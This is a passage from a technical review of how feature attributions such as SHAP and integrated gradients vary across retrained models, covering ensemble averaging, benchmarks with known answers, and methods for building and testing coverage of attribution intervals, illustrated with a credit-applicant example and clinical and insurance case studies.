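| German Credit | 29.1% | 20.5% | 16.5% |
| Adult | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Seizure | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin dosing | 5.0% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 3.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.9% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Colorectal tissue | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

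For 57% of the test applicants in German Credit, at least two of the 24 single networks trained on that dataset predicted different labels. Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never gave the same applicant two different labels.

For labels, a close vote does seem to identify doubtful cases. On German Credit, an ordinary ensemble of 20 was right for 74.7% of applicants. The selective ensemble answered correctly for 66.4% and abstained on 16.5%, so the majority vote must have been right for only about half of the applicants on whom the selective ensemble abstained. The figures for Adult and Taiwanese Credit imply similar rates of 50% and 52%.

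However, the test applies only to the labels. The seizure data had the lowest abstention rate of all seven datasets, but also the least overlap between the top features of individual networks. Abstaining made the averaged attributions noticeably more consistent only on datasets where it happened often, such as German Credit.

These experiments also give little reason to think that larger ensembles had learned more about borrowers. On Taiwanese Credit, single networks had an average accuracy of 82.0%, and ordinary ensembles of 20 had 82.2%. Prediction accuracy doesn't measure whether attributions are accurate. Checking that requires data where the features that matter are already known.

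### Tests with known answers

Janizek (2022), in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, ran such a test on 240 datasets. Some had independent features, some had groups of correlated features, and some used real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. In each dataset, Janizek picked some features at random and used a known function to compute the outcome from them. The functions ranged from a simple linear one to one in which pairs of features mattered only in combination. A method scored well if it ranked the features that had produced the outcome highest. A score of 0 meant random performance and 1 meant a perfect ranking.

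Every method was perfect when the features were independent and the outcome was linear. All methods tended to do poorly on real gene-expression data, where features are highly correlated, and results varied widely between datasets. To test whether explaining the most accurate model would help, Janizek trained twenty models of each of three types on bootstrap samples of two datasets with correlated features. Types of model that predicted better also found more of the true features. Within a type, however, the correlation between test error and feature discovery was between −0.22 and 0.19 and never statistically significant. Twenty models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but there is no sign that choosing the best predictor would reliably help.

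On average, ensembles found more of the true features than single models did, and their results varied less. This held across types of dataset and model, and also with integrated gradients. Ensembling helped more than stronger regularisation did, and the improvement did not depend on better predictions. Ensembling also raised the average cosine similarity between attributions from different bootstrap samples from 0.77 to 0.98. That rise is weak evidence of accuracy, much weaker than the recovery of true features, because cancelling noise over about 15 models would produce it, according to the formula for $r_K$, which also holds for cosine similarity.

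Janizek's explanation is that false associations cancel over repeated training while true ones remain. If a gene that affects the outcome has two near-copies, each model may attribute the outcome to any of the three, but the true gene will be chosen more often if it predicts even slightly better. This can work only if the true gene is in the data, as it was in the benchmark, where every outcome came from features given to the models. If a laboratory hadn't measured the relevant gene, every model would attribute the outcome to its near-copies, and the average would consistently do the same.

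The benchmark also measures global importance. Its main results use SAGE values, which divide the model's reduction in test error among the features. Loss isn't linear in the model, so the linearity result doesn't apply to these values. The SAGE results also don't show whether averaging gives the right sign to the attribution for a particular applicant's credit lines.

Janizek then explained an ensemble of 100 boosted-tree models that predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together in cells from 285 leukaemia patients. The most important genes indicated how mature the cancer cells were, and a separate dataset of cell lines supported this. The finding is useful to biologists, but it is little evidence that averaging makes attributions more accurate, because the analysis doesn't show that a single model would have missed it.

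### Noise in saliency maps

Averaging also makes image attributions look far better. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks of each of three architectures on two sets of small photographs, with different random starting weights. For each image, they divided the size of the mean attribution map by the size of its standard deviation across networks, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

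$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

For an 18-layer network on one dataset, the average ratio of the part of the map that stayed the same to the part that changed with training was 0.59 for input gradients, 0.70 for integrated gradients, 1.00 for LIME and 0.39 for SHAP. The changing part was larger for every method except LIME. Averaging $n$ networks multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt n$, so 30 networks raise it about 5.5-fold, which Woerl and colleagues say brings every method well above 1.

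That is slightly too optimistic, because an average of 30 maps of pure noise would still give a ratio of about 0.18. The lowest value in the study was 0.25, for SHAP with another architecture. Subtracting the expected noise leaves about 0.17, and averaging 30 networks would raise that only to about 1.

The more basic limit is that "signal" here means whatever the networks have in common. If all of them recognised horses by a watermark, the watermark would count as signal. Woerl and colleagues warn that averaging removes only one influence unrelated to the subject of study and leaves others, such as the architecture and the training settings. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that many saliency methods can produce the same map regardless of the weights in a network's upper layers. Such a method would be very consistent because it ignores much of the model. Conversely, Woerl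 and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be noisy because it responds closely to the features each network uses. Choosing an attribution method for its high signal-to-noise ratio could therefore mean choosing a less faithful one.

Newer benchmarks with known answers don't necessarily fill this gap. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attributions for single inputs on artificial data with 20 features, and in its linear task an exact formula gives the correct scores. But it trains only one network per dataset and uses it for every attribution method. Each of its four seeds changes both the dataset and the network, so the spread of its results doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Researchers could extend this design by training 30 networks on each dataset. Averaging is already known to reduce the squared error by the variance between networks, so the experiment would be useful for measuring how much error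 remains.

### Rankings that the models do not share

Laberge and colleagues object to ranking features by their mean attributions because this puts every pair of features in order, even when the models disagree. It can even reverse an order that holds in every model. Suppose the credit lines score 1 in one model and −1 in another, while short employment scores 0.5 in both. The credit lines have the larger effect in each model, but their mean is 0, so the mean ranking puts short employment first.

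Laberge and colleagues examined how common unsupported orderings are by training about 1,000 networks on each of two regression datasets and explaining their predictions with Shapley values and integrated gradients. They kept the networks that predicted better than a random forest. The mean ranking included the orderings that all these networks shared, but also many that some networks contradicted. They conclude that mean rankings are less trustworthy than the shared orderings.

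This experiment can't show that the mean is wrong. Laberge and colleagues had no true ranking to compare against, so they counted an ordering as trustworthy only if both the mean and the unanimous networks supported it. An ordering backed by 999 of 1,000 networks therefore counted against the mean. They also proved that when all networks agree on the signs of two features' attributions, any order the networks share for those features also appears in the mean ranking. The unanimous orderings were therefore likely to do well on this measure whether or not they were correct.

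Their other complaint is that adding a model can reverse an order in the mean ranking but can only remove one from the unanimous list. The best reply is to report a standard error for the mean gap between two features' scores. If the gap averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6 across models, its standard error is 0.27 with five models, and the bank shouldn't rank the features. With 144 models the standard error is 0.05, and a reversal becomes unlikely. The unanimous list, by contrast, ranks fewer pairs as models are added, because 144 models would almost never all agree on a pair like this one.

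A small standard error means only that the bank has estimated the average precisely. If the bank deploys the averaged model, the mean ranking is correct for that model even if its member models disagree. If the bank wants to draw conclusions about borrowers, it should also report the share of models that support each ordering.

### Many good ensembles

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici raise the more general difficulty that many ensembles may also fit the data equally well. For example, different weightings of models A and B fit the bank's records equally well but give our applicant's credit lines different scores, so averaging still involves an arbitrary choice, now among ensembles instead of models.

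The second choice is arguably narrower in practice. Once a bank has fixed its data, type of model and training settings, equally weighted averages over more and more seeds approach a single limit, so anyone who repeats the procedure with enough seeds will get nearly the same scores. Scores from single models keep varying with the seed, so averaging helps an applicant who would otherwise get different reasons after every retraining.

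The limit of the average still depends on the training procedure, and another equally accurate procedure may lead to a different limit. Woerl and colleagues also considered averaging over architectures, but saw no obvious way to choose which to include. The bank can at least check the most important alternatives. It could average the attributions from 30 neural networks and, separately, from 30 sets of boosted trees trained on different bootstrap samples, using the same baseline for both. If the credit lines scored 0.10 in the first average and −0.05 in the second, with standard errors of 0.01, retraining more models of either kind would not resolve the difference.

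## Whether intervals around attributions can be trusted

With a standard error of 0.01, the 95% interval for the neural networks' average score for the credit lines runs from 0.08 to 0.12. The boosted trees' interval runs from −0.07 to −0.03. The intervals don't overlap, so at most one can contain the score that the credit lines would get under the true relationship, though each may contain the long-run average score from its model's training procedure.

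Coverage is how often an interval contains the value it should contain, so we can't judge it without first choosing that value. For BayesSHAP, it is the deployed model's exact score. Marx and colleagues choose the attribution of the best possible model. Let $f^*$ be the model in a chosen class with the lowest expected loss over the whole population, and let $\phi(f)$ be the attribution under model $f$. A 95% interval $C$ should then satisfy

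$$P(\phi(f^*) \in C) \ge 0.95$$

If the bank collected a new set of records many times and computed an interval from each set, at least 95% of the intervals would contain $\phi(f^*)$. When the class includes the true relationship and the loss is lowest for the true probabilities, $f^*$ is the true relationship. Otherwise it is only the best approximation in the class.

### Three ways to build an interval

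The first construction needs no prior. For simple classes of models, learning theory supplies a margin $\epsilon_n$ such that, with probability at least 95%, no model's loss $L_n$ on the $n$ training records differs from its expected loss $L$ by more than $\epsilon_n$. Then for every model $f$ in the class,

$$L_n(f^*) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon_n \le L(f) + \epsilon_n \le L_n(f) + 2\epsilon_n$$

The middle step holds because $f^*$ has the lowest expected loss. Therefore $f^*$ lies in the Rashomon set with tolerance $2\epsilon_n$, and the lowest and highest attributions in that set form the interval. This argument justifies the tolerance $2\epsilon_n$, whereas a round figure such as 1% has no such justification.

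To find the two ends, Marx and colleagues train models on a mixture of the attribution and the loss:

$$J_\lambda(f) = \lambda\,\phi(f) + (1-\lambda)\,L_n(f)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers the attribution but makes the model less accurate. The lower end of the interval is the lowest attribution found, over a series of $\lambda$ values, among models whose loss is still within the margin. Reversing the sign of $\phi$ gives the upper end. For a neural network, training may not reach the true extreme, in which case the interval is too short and the guarantee no longer holds.

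The second construction requires a prior and a way to draw models from the exact posterior. It draws 100 models, computes the attribution under each, and uses the 2nd and 99th smallest values as the ends of the interval. The attribution under a 101st model from the same posterior would be equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps around the sorted values, and 97 of these gaps lie between the two ends. The interval therefore contains that attribution with probability of about 96%. This guarantee applies to the data the bank actually has, provided the prior is right.

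Since exact posterior draws are rarely available for neural networks, the third construction needs only a prior. It borrows from conformal prediction, which calibrates intervals on cases with known answers:

1. Draw a model from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Keep the real inputs, but simulate new outcomes from this model.
3. Train on the simulated data in the usual way, and record the distance between the trained model's attribution and the true one.
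4. Repeat this 100 times and take the 96th smallest distance, $\tau$.
5. Train on the real data and report the resulting attribution plus or minus $\tau$.

The simulation compares trained models with a known truth, so it includes systematic training errors, such as those caused by a penalty on large weights. But the 95% guarantee holds only on average over true models drawn from the prior, so coverage could be 99% for most of them and far lower for a few.

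### Refits that miss the true importance

Many analysts use a simpler method: they refit the model on parts of the data and treat the spread of the attributions as an interval. Marx and colleagues show that this can fail. In their example, the outcome equals the first of three features plus noise, and the second feature has no effect but is highly correlated with the first. They drew 100 subsamples of one dataset, fitted a linear model to each, and measured global importance by the mean absolute Shapley value. The refits consistently underestimated the first feature's importance.

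The subsamples all come from one dataset, so the refits share its sampling error. Suppose the noise in these records happens to correlate slightly with the second feature, and least squares gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 1 and 0. Errors of this size would not be unusual with 100 records and a correlation of 0.99 between the features, as in the earlier regression example. The refits would then scatter around 0.4 and 0.6, and adding more of them would not bring their average closer to 1 and 0.

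An interval with the wrong centre can still contain the true value if it is wide enough. When least squares is refitted on $m$ of the $n$ records, the estimates have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/m - 1}$ times the true standard error. The table gives the coverage of intervals formed from the middle 95% of many refits.

| Records in each subsample | Spread relative to the standard error | Coverage |
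|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.23 | 35% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 49% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 95% |

Large subsamples overlap so much that the models fitted to them hardly differ. The error these models share centers their attributions on the wrong values, and the models are too similar for the spread of their attributions to reflect that error. Subsamples of half the records avoid this excessive similarity, as do bootstrap samples.

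Neither choice corrects a bias in training. In this example, ridge regression with a penalty equivalent to a standard normal prior would, on average, give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, because the penalty spreads weight across correlated features. Even refits on new datasets would centre on those values.

### Coverage with a known truth

To measure coverage, Marx and colleagues drew 100 sets of true weights from a standard normal distribution and simulated 100 records from each. The first two features had a correlation of 0.99, and the third was independent. The simple method used 100 ridge refits. The target coverage was 95% for all methods.

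| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refits | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Loss margin | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The refit intervals were about a quarter as wide as the Bayesian ones. A normal interval with the right centre but a quarter of the proper width would cover the true value only about 39% of the time, so narrowness alone can explain the failure.

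The loss-margin intervals, by contrast, are too wide. For 100 records, one term of the learning-theory bound alone makes the tolerance at least 0.73, whereas an ordinary 95% interval for a regression weight corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.04. Width grows with the square root of the tolerance, so the bound makes the interval more than four times as wide as necessary. A bank that used the bound could rarely draw any conclusion about the credit lines.

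The Bayesian and conformal results mostly confirm the mathematics, because the true weights came from the same prior that the methods used. Testing the methods with the wrong prior is more useful. When the true weights had a mean of 1 instead of 0, Bayesian coverage fell to 75.1%, while conformal coverage was 98.7%. When the true weights varied less than under the prior, coverage stayed above 95% for both methods.

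The fall to 75% is surprisingly large. With 100 records, assuming a mean of 0 instead of 1 moves the posterior by only about a tenth of a standard deviation for the third weight and for the sum of the first two. It leaves the difference between the first two unchanged. This should lower coverage by a few percentage points, so something else in the experiment may have contributed.

A prior that is wrong about the difference between the weights makes the intervals much less reliable, because the records contain so little information about that difference. If the true weights were 2 and −2, the Bayesian 95% interval for each weight, based on the standard normal prior, would contain the true value only about half the time. Conformal intervals depend on the prior less directly, since they use it only to simulate how far the fitted weights fall from the true ones. For a weight fitted by least squares,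 that distance doesn't depend on the true weights.

Choosing a prior is harder for a neural network. Marx and colleagues mostly used Gaussian distributions for the network's weights. On handwritten digits, their conformal intervals shrank quickly with more training images and were negligible at 10,000. Engine displacement, horsepower and vehicle weight all had high importance with little uncertainty in data on cars' fuel consumption. These features are strongly correlated, so based on the linear analysis, we would expect wide intervals. The narrow intervals may reflect the prior more than the data, and we can't check them because the true importances are unknown.

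### Correcting intervals from refits

Someone who can't justify a prior may prefer to repair the refit method. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, separate a fixed model's importance scores from the average scores that a training procedure would produce on new datasets. They estimate the second by averaging over refits. With $k$ refits whose scores have variance $s^2$, the usual variance of the average is $s^2/k$. This goes to zero as $k$ grows, even though the bank has collected no new records. They therefore borrow a correction from research on model accuracy:

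$$\left(\frac1k + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

With 15 refits, each trained on two thirds of the records and tested on the rest, the corrected interval is almost three times as wide as the usual one.

Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested such intervals on simulated datasets of 1,000 records, repeating each setting 1,000 times with linear models and boosted trees. Without the correction, coverage was generally poor for global SHAP importance and for permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values. The correction improves coverage, but its assumptions often fail in practice. The documentation of *xplainfi* (2026), a software package that offers the correction, also describes coverage as improved but imperfect.

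Missing data can also make intervals too narrow. When Golchian and Wright filled each gap with a single estimate, the intervals left out the uncertainty about that estimate. Filling the gaps several times with different plausible values brought coverage much closer to 95% in most cases. Golchian and Wright always measured coverage of the average over refits, so even perfect coverage would not show that the training procedure was unbiased.

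Some intervals for global importance have stronger guarantees. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proves that its intervals reach the intended coverage in large samples, under stated assumptions. The method needs cross-fitting, which means training on some records and computing importance on others. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) found that without cross-fitting, coverage of random-forest intervals never exceeded 50% in one set of simulations and sometimes fell to zero. The 2026 proof doesn't extend to an interval for our applicant. A population average uses every record, while her own score depends on the few records near hers, and according to the 2026 paper, intervals for single inputs are likely to cover too rarely in finite samples.

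### First-order propagation

Refitting is expensive, so some researchers calculate the spread from a formula. Write $e(\omega)$ for the attribution as a function of the network's weights $\omega$. If the weights have covariance $\Sigma$ and vary only slightly, the attribution changes almost linearly with them, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[e] \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^\top, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial e_i}{\partial \omega_j}$$

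Changing each weight slightly and recomputing the attribution gives the matrix $J$. The formula then converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the scores, and it is exact for a linear model. It also works for noise in the input if $J$ contains derivatives with respect to the features.

In *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025) compared the formula with direct simulation. They added Gaussian noise to the inputs or the weights of two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for fuel consumption, and measured how much five attribution methods varied. They conclude that attribution methods often fail to propagate uncertainty reliably.

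All the failures involved noise in the input. For digits, the gradient-based methods varied by the same amount however small the noise was. This could happen if some of the network's ReLU units sat exactly at the point where they switch on, so that the slightest noise changed the slope by a fixed amount. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they removed the ReLU units. For fuel consumption, input gradients and a related method didn't vary at all under small noise. It seems wrong to count this as a failure, because networks of this kind are linear within small regions and so the slope is constant there.

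When the noise was in the weights, the formula matched the simulation for every method, dataset and noise level. This is encouraging for model uncertainty, but the test was easy because Chiaburu and colleagues changed only the weights of the final layer. A regression network's output and its integrated gradients are both normally linear in those weights, which makes the formula exact for integrated gradients. Networks trained from different seeds differ in every layer, often by a lot.

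The agreement also provides no evidence about coverage. The researchers chose the noise level, and doubling it doubles the width of the intervals. The formula only passes on the uncertainty it is given, so meaningful intervals would require a covariance $\Sigma$ that reflects what the bank's records leave uncertain.

### Whether added uncertainty reaches the scores

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, by Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), tests conveyance, its term for whether a controlled increase in epistemic uncertainty shows up in the right features. It uses the variance of each feature's score across random passes through a network. These variances are the diagonal of the covariance matrix discussed earlier. The passes use Monte Carlo dropout or dropconnect, which removes random weights instead of whole units.

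The study measures conveyance in two ways. For tabular data, the first test moves one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and checks whether that feature's rank by variance improves. If the rank goes from $r$ to $r'$, the improvement is $(r - r')/r$. The second test measures how closely the variances match a first-order forecast for the same dropout. The table shows results for wine quality with dropout, along with repeatability, which is the rank correlation between repeated calculations for the same input.

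| Attribution method | Rank improvement | Match with forecast | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Input × gradient | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Sampled SHAP | −0.50 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| LIME | −2.01 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Averaged over the 11 wine features, the rank improvement is 0.73 if the altered feature always moves to first place, about −0.65 if its new rank is random, and −2.02 if it always drops to last place. The first three methods therefore almost always ranked the altered feature first, SHAP did about as well as chance, and LIME almost always ranked it last.

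The near-perfect results for the gradient-based methods are less impressive than they look because a score's spread grows with distance from the baseline, as in the regression example. Moving a feature four standard deviations away would therefore improve its rank even if the model were no less certain about that feature's effect. SHAP's poor results probably reflect estimation error, because each pass used new random samples.

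One measure of conveyance checks whether uncertainty appears where we expect it, and the other checks whether it agrees with a formula. The two had almost no correlation across inputs, so the study recommends using several metrics. Other metrics can reverse the ranking of methods. SHAP had the best smoothness score of the five methods, meaning that similar inputs had similar uncertainty attributions, but repeating its calculation for a single input gave nearly unrelated rankings. On handwritten digits, every method had a negative rank improvement, and the study can't determine whether the attributions or the metric were at fault.

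None of these metrics measures coverage. A method could score perfectly on both conveyance measures and still give intervals half as wide as they should be. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) similarly checks only whether its intervals are wider where 100 bootstrap refits vary more. This can show that the intervals rank inputs correctly by uncertainty, but not that they are wide enough.

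### Dropout, few seeds and the wrong class of model

The width of a dropout interval depends on the dropout rate. For a unit with activation $a$ and dropout probability $p$, the first-order formula uses a variance of $p(1-p)a^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide if the activations stay the same. The formula does not include the number of training records, so the interval need not narrow as the bank adds more. The wine study chose $p$ by how well the network predicted, not by how much its attributions should vary.

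Retraining with different seeds avoids this setting but measures only one source of uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that averaging over seeds reduces the variation from training but not the variation from the choice of data. For least squares, a seed-based interval would have zero width. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) adds simulated variation in the training outcomes and reports much better coverage for about 30% more training time. Its intervals are for predictions, so it is unknown how much attributions would benefit.

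Intervals based on only a few seeds also have low coverage. If $K$ models come from the same distribution, the range of their scores contains the next model's score with probability $(K-1)/(K+1)$. This is 67% for five networks, and reaching 95% requires 39. Even then, the range predicts the score from another training run, not the true relationship.

Training with more seeds also can't reveal an error that every model shares. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on a curve that rises and falls steeply in one region. Regularisation made the networks miss the curve there, but they missed it in similar ways, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low. Much of their error was instead included in the estimate of noise in the data. An attribution interval from such an ensemble would be narrow in the region where the networks had the wrong slopes.

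The three constructions of Marx and colleagues differ in what they guarantee when no model in the class is correct. The loss-margin argument requires only that $f^*$ be the best model in the class, so its interval still covers the attribution of $f^*$. The Bayesian and conformal guarantees no longer apply, because they assume that the truth comes from the prior. None of the three is guaranteed to cover the true relationship. Comparing different types of model can give some warning of this problem, but agreement between them wouldn't rule out a shared error.

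A bank could also test its intervals before showing them to anyone. It would treat model A as the truth, simulate repayment for every customer in its records, rerun its whole procedure, and check whether the interval for our applicant's credit lines contains 0.4. It would repeat this a few hundred times, then do the same with model B and a true score of −0.2. If the intervals contain the true score far less than 95% of the time in either case, the bank shouldn't call them 95% intervals. With 30 networks per interval and 200 simulated datasets, the test takes 6,000 training runs for each assumed truth, which is practical for small tabular models but not for large networks.

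## When accounting for uncertainty changes a conclusion

An interval can have perfect coverage and still not change what the bank tells the applicant. Her debt raised her risk whether its attribution is 1.2 or 1.8. But if the interval for her credit lines includes zero, the bank can't tell whether they raised or lowered her risk.

Other good models change a conclusion if a feature drops out of the main reasons, if the sign of its attribution becomes undetermined, or if the models no longer support ranking one feature above another. The contradictions that Brunet and colleagues found in 0.2% to 46.6% of their comparisons of top-three features are changes of sign. In practice, a conclusion also changes when seeing the uncertainty leads someone to make a different decision.

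For the sign, the spread matters only in relation to the size of the score. If a score is roughly normal across models, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, at least 95% of the models agree on the sign only when $|\mu|$ is greater than about $1.64s$. For a ranking, we need the spread of the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i - R_j) = \mathrm{Var}(R_i) + \mathrm{Var}(R_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

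Suppose one feature scores 1.0 and another 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores have a correlation of 0.99 across models, the first feature scores higher in 99.8% of them. If the correlation is −0.99, the first feature scores higher in only 58%. The error bars are the same in both cases, so a chart with a separate error bar for each feature can't show whether a ranking holds.

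### Hospital stays and cancer survival

Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025), in *UbiQTree*, measured the uncertainty of SHAP values in random forests trained on three clinical datasets. Their method saves the cost of retraining by resampling the trees of a single forest:

1. Give each tree a weight that increases with its accuracy on the records missing from its own bootstrap sample.
2. Draw random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces shares that add up to 1, and pick trees in these proportions to form a sub-ensemble.
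3. Compute SHAP values for each tree in the sub-ensemble and average them.
4. Repeat this 20 to 50 times, then calculate each feature's standard deviation across sub-ensembles and how consistently its score keeps the same sign.

They split the variance of a score into three parts. The "aleatoric" part is the average variance between trees in the same sub-ensemble. This is an unusual use of the word, because it refers to randomness in training rather than noise in the outcome. The "epistemic" part is the variance between the averages of different sub-ensembles. With $s$ for the sub-ensemble, these two parts already add up to the total:

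$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = E_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(\phi \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(E[\phi \mid s]\big)$$

The third part, "entanglement", is the covariance between a sub-ensemble's average score and its variance. It can't belong in this sum, because it has units of score cubed and the other terms have units of score squared. Used separately, it can still indicate whether higher scores come with more spread.

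The hospital model used intensive-care records to sort patients by length of stay. Its highest-scoring features were the number of transfers within the hospital, clinical notes and callouts, which flag a patient for possible discharge or transfer from intensive care. The ovarian cancer model sorted records into four risk classes, and the breast cancer model predicted survival.

| Prediction | Three highest-scoring features | Standard deviation | Sign stability |
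|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay, short | Transfers, notes, callouts | 0.065–0.133 | 74.5–79.8% |
| Hospital stay, medium | Transfers, callouts, notes | 0.101–0.148 | 46.5–73.0% |
| Hospital stay, long | Transfers, notes, callouts | 0.125–0.139 | 47.8–66.0% |
| Ovarian cancer, no risk | Alcohol, socioeconomic status, previous treatment | 0.039–0.056 | 21.2–55.0% |
| Ovarian cancer, low risk | Socioeconomic status, age, symptoms | 0.012–0.026 | 43.0–53.5% |
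| Ovarian cancer, medium risk | Socioeconomic status, alcohol, previous treatment | 0.016–0.022 | 32.0–53.8% |
| Ovarian cancer, high risk | Socioeconomic status, alcohol, menstrual history | 0.021–0.027 | 30.5–55.8% |
| Breast cancer survival | Age, lymph nodes examined, tumour size | 0.031–0.034 | 96.0–97.9% |

By this measure, a doctor who concluded from the hospital model that callouts point towards a medium stay would have to withdraw the claim, but conclusions about direction from the breast cancer model would still hold. Dubey and colleagues trained both models, so neither case is a published clinical finding that someone later revised or confirmed.

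Dubey and colleagues also found that features with higher average scores tended to have larger standard deviations. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.89 for hospital stays, 0.79 for breast cancer and between 0.17 and 0.52 for ovarian cancer. They conclude that the most important features have the least reliable explanations, even in the breast cancer model, although that model's top features kept their signs at least 96% of the time. If one feature's scores are ten times another's in every sub-ensemble, its standard deviation is also ten times as large, but its sign is just as reliable.

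Their proposed thresholds have the same weakness. They suggest retraining the model if the standard deviation is 0.1 or more, asking an expert if it is between 0.05 and 0.1, and accepting smaller values for automated decisions. The top features for low, medium and high ovarian cancer risk would all be accepted under this rule, although none had a sign stability above 56%. The ovarian model may have learned little for the attributions to explain. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55.7%. If this is the micro-averaged version that Dubey and colleagues used for the other two models, it equals accuracy, and always answering "no risk" would have scored 60%.

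The low sign stabilities are also hard to interpret. If sign stability is the share of sub-ensembles with the more common sign, it can be as low as 21% only when many scores are exactly zero. If the calculation pools patients, ordinary differences between them would also lower sign stability. The published algorithm adds half the variance across trees to every score, which breaks completeness and can make a slightly negative score positive.

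More importantly, the sub-ensembles are much less stable than a whole forest. With the settings for the hospital data, two draws using the same proportions pick the same tree about two thirds of the time, so one or two trees usually dominate a sub-ensemble. Given the training data, the trees in a random forest are independent, so averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation of a single tree's score tenfold. A standard deviation of 0.13 across sub-ensembles is therefore consistent with less than 0.02 across forests retrained on the same data. In the hospital results, individual trees disagree, but a second forest might give nearly the same reasons as the first. The signs of the breast cancer attributions were stable even across these small groups of trees, so they would probably also be stable if the forest were retrained with a new seed. Neither result includes the variation that would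 come from a different sample of patients.

### Inputs on which the models disagree

In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues tested whether attributions are worse for inputs with uncertain predictions. They repeatedly trained gradient-boosted trees and neural networks on the Adult income data, COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, changing the initial state and the subset of training records each time. They classed an input as uncertain if the spread of the models' predictions for it was unusually wide by a standard outlier rule.

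They compared these inputs with the rest on several measures of quality. The table for the Adult data gives the variance of the scores across models in thousandths. Monotonicity measures whether the model's performance changes steadily as features are added in order of importance. Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's score and the change in the prediction when the feature is removed. Each cell gives the value for ordinary inputs, then for uncertain ones.

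| Method | Variance | Monotonicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.07 → 0.39 | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.00 → −0.01 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.00 → −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.19 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.82 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.00 → 46.48 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 20.35 → 19.97 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.00 → −0.02 |

Shaikhina and colleagues conclude that attributions fail on uncertain inputs. Their evidence for a general failure is weak, because only the variance changed much. The faithfulness results can't show a decline, since the correlation was already zero for ordinary inputs, even with exact Shapley values. The measure may be flawed, because the correlation should be high for any nearly linear model.

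Completeness also makes some increase in variance unavoidable, so only the size of the increase is informative. For age, the variance of the exact Shapley values rose from 0.142 thousandths for ordinary inputs to 0.851 thousandths for uncertain ones. If the scores are roughly normal across models, a score with a mean of 0.02 would be negative in about 5% of the models for an ordinary input and 25% for an uncertain one. A score with a mean of 0.1 would be positive in nearly every model for either kind of input.

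This makes the result compatible with Brunet and colleagues' finding that predictive uncertainty was often a poor predictor of whether models agreed on the top five features and their signs. A large attribution score can vary a lot without leaving the top five or changing sign. Shaikhina and colleagues also compared extreme cases with all the others, whereas a correlation across all applicants depends on the ordinary cases too.

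### An insurer that chose its model by its attributions

Shaikhina and colleagues also describe an anonymised case from motor insurance. A data scientist trained several random forests to predict which customers would make a claim, using different subsets of about 500 features. All the models performed similarly well in cross-validation, so she showed their SHAP values to an expert on her team. In some models, past accidents and near misses lowered the predicted risk for certain drivers. This made no sense to either of them, and driving history was available only for existing customers, so they discarded the models that used it.

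The model they deployed was as accurate in cross-validation as the ones they had rejected. But in use, it rated more new customers as low risk, and underwriters had to assess more cases by hand. The data scientist suspected that it was missing risky customers, but she couldn't check because she wouldn't know the true outcomes for months. She retired it early to protect the company's business and reputation.

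The team had treated the odd sign as a reliable fact about each rejected model, without checking whether the models were uncertain about these drivers. If half of the retrained models had given past accidents a positive score, the sign would have been a poor reason to reject a model. We can't tell whether checking would have led to a better choice, since a model with driving history might have done just as badly on new customers. But the case shows that attributions can determine which model a company uses, so an unstable sign can affect every customer, including those who never ask for an explanation.

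### How agreement grows with the number of records

Since more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, it should also make good models agree more on their attributions. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) tested this on five tabular datasets. For each dataset, it took the best three of 17 types of model and trained them on 16 records, then 32, and so on up to the full training set. It measured each feature's global importance by the mean absolute SHAP value on a separate test set.

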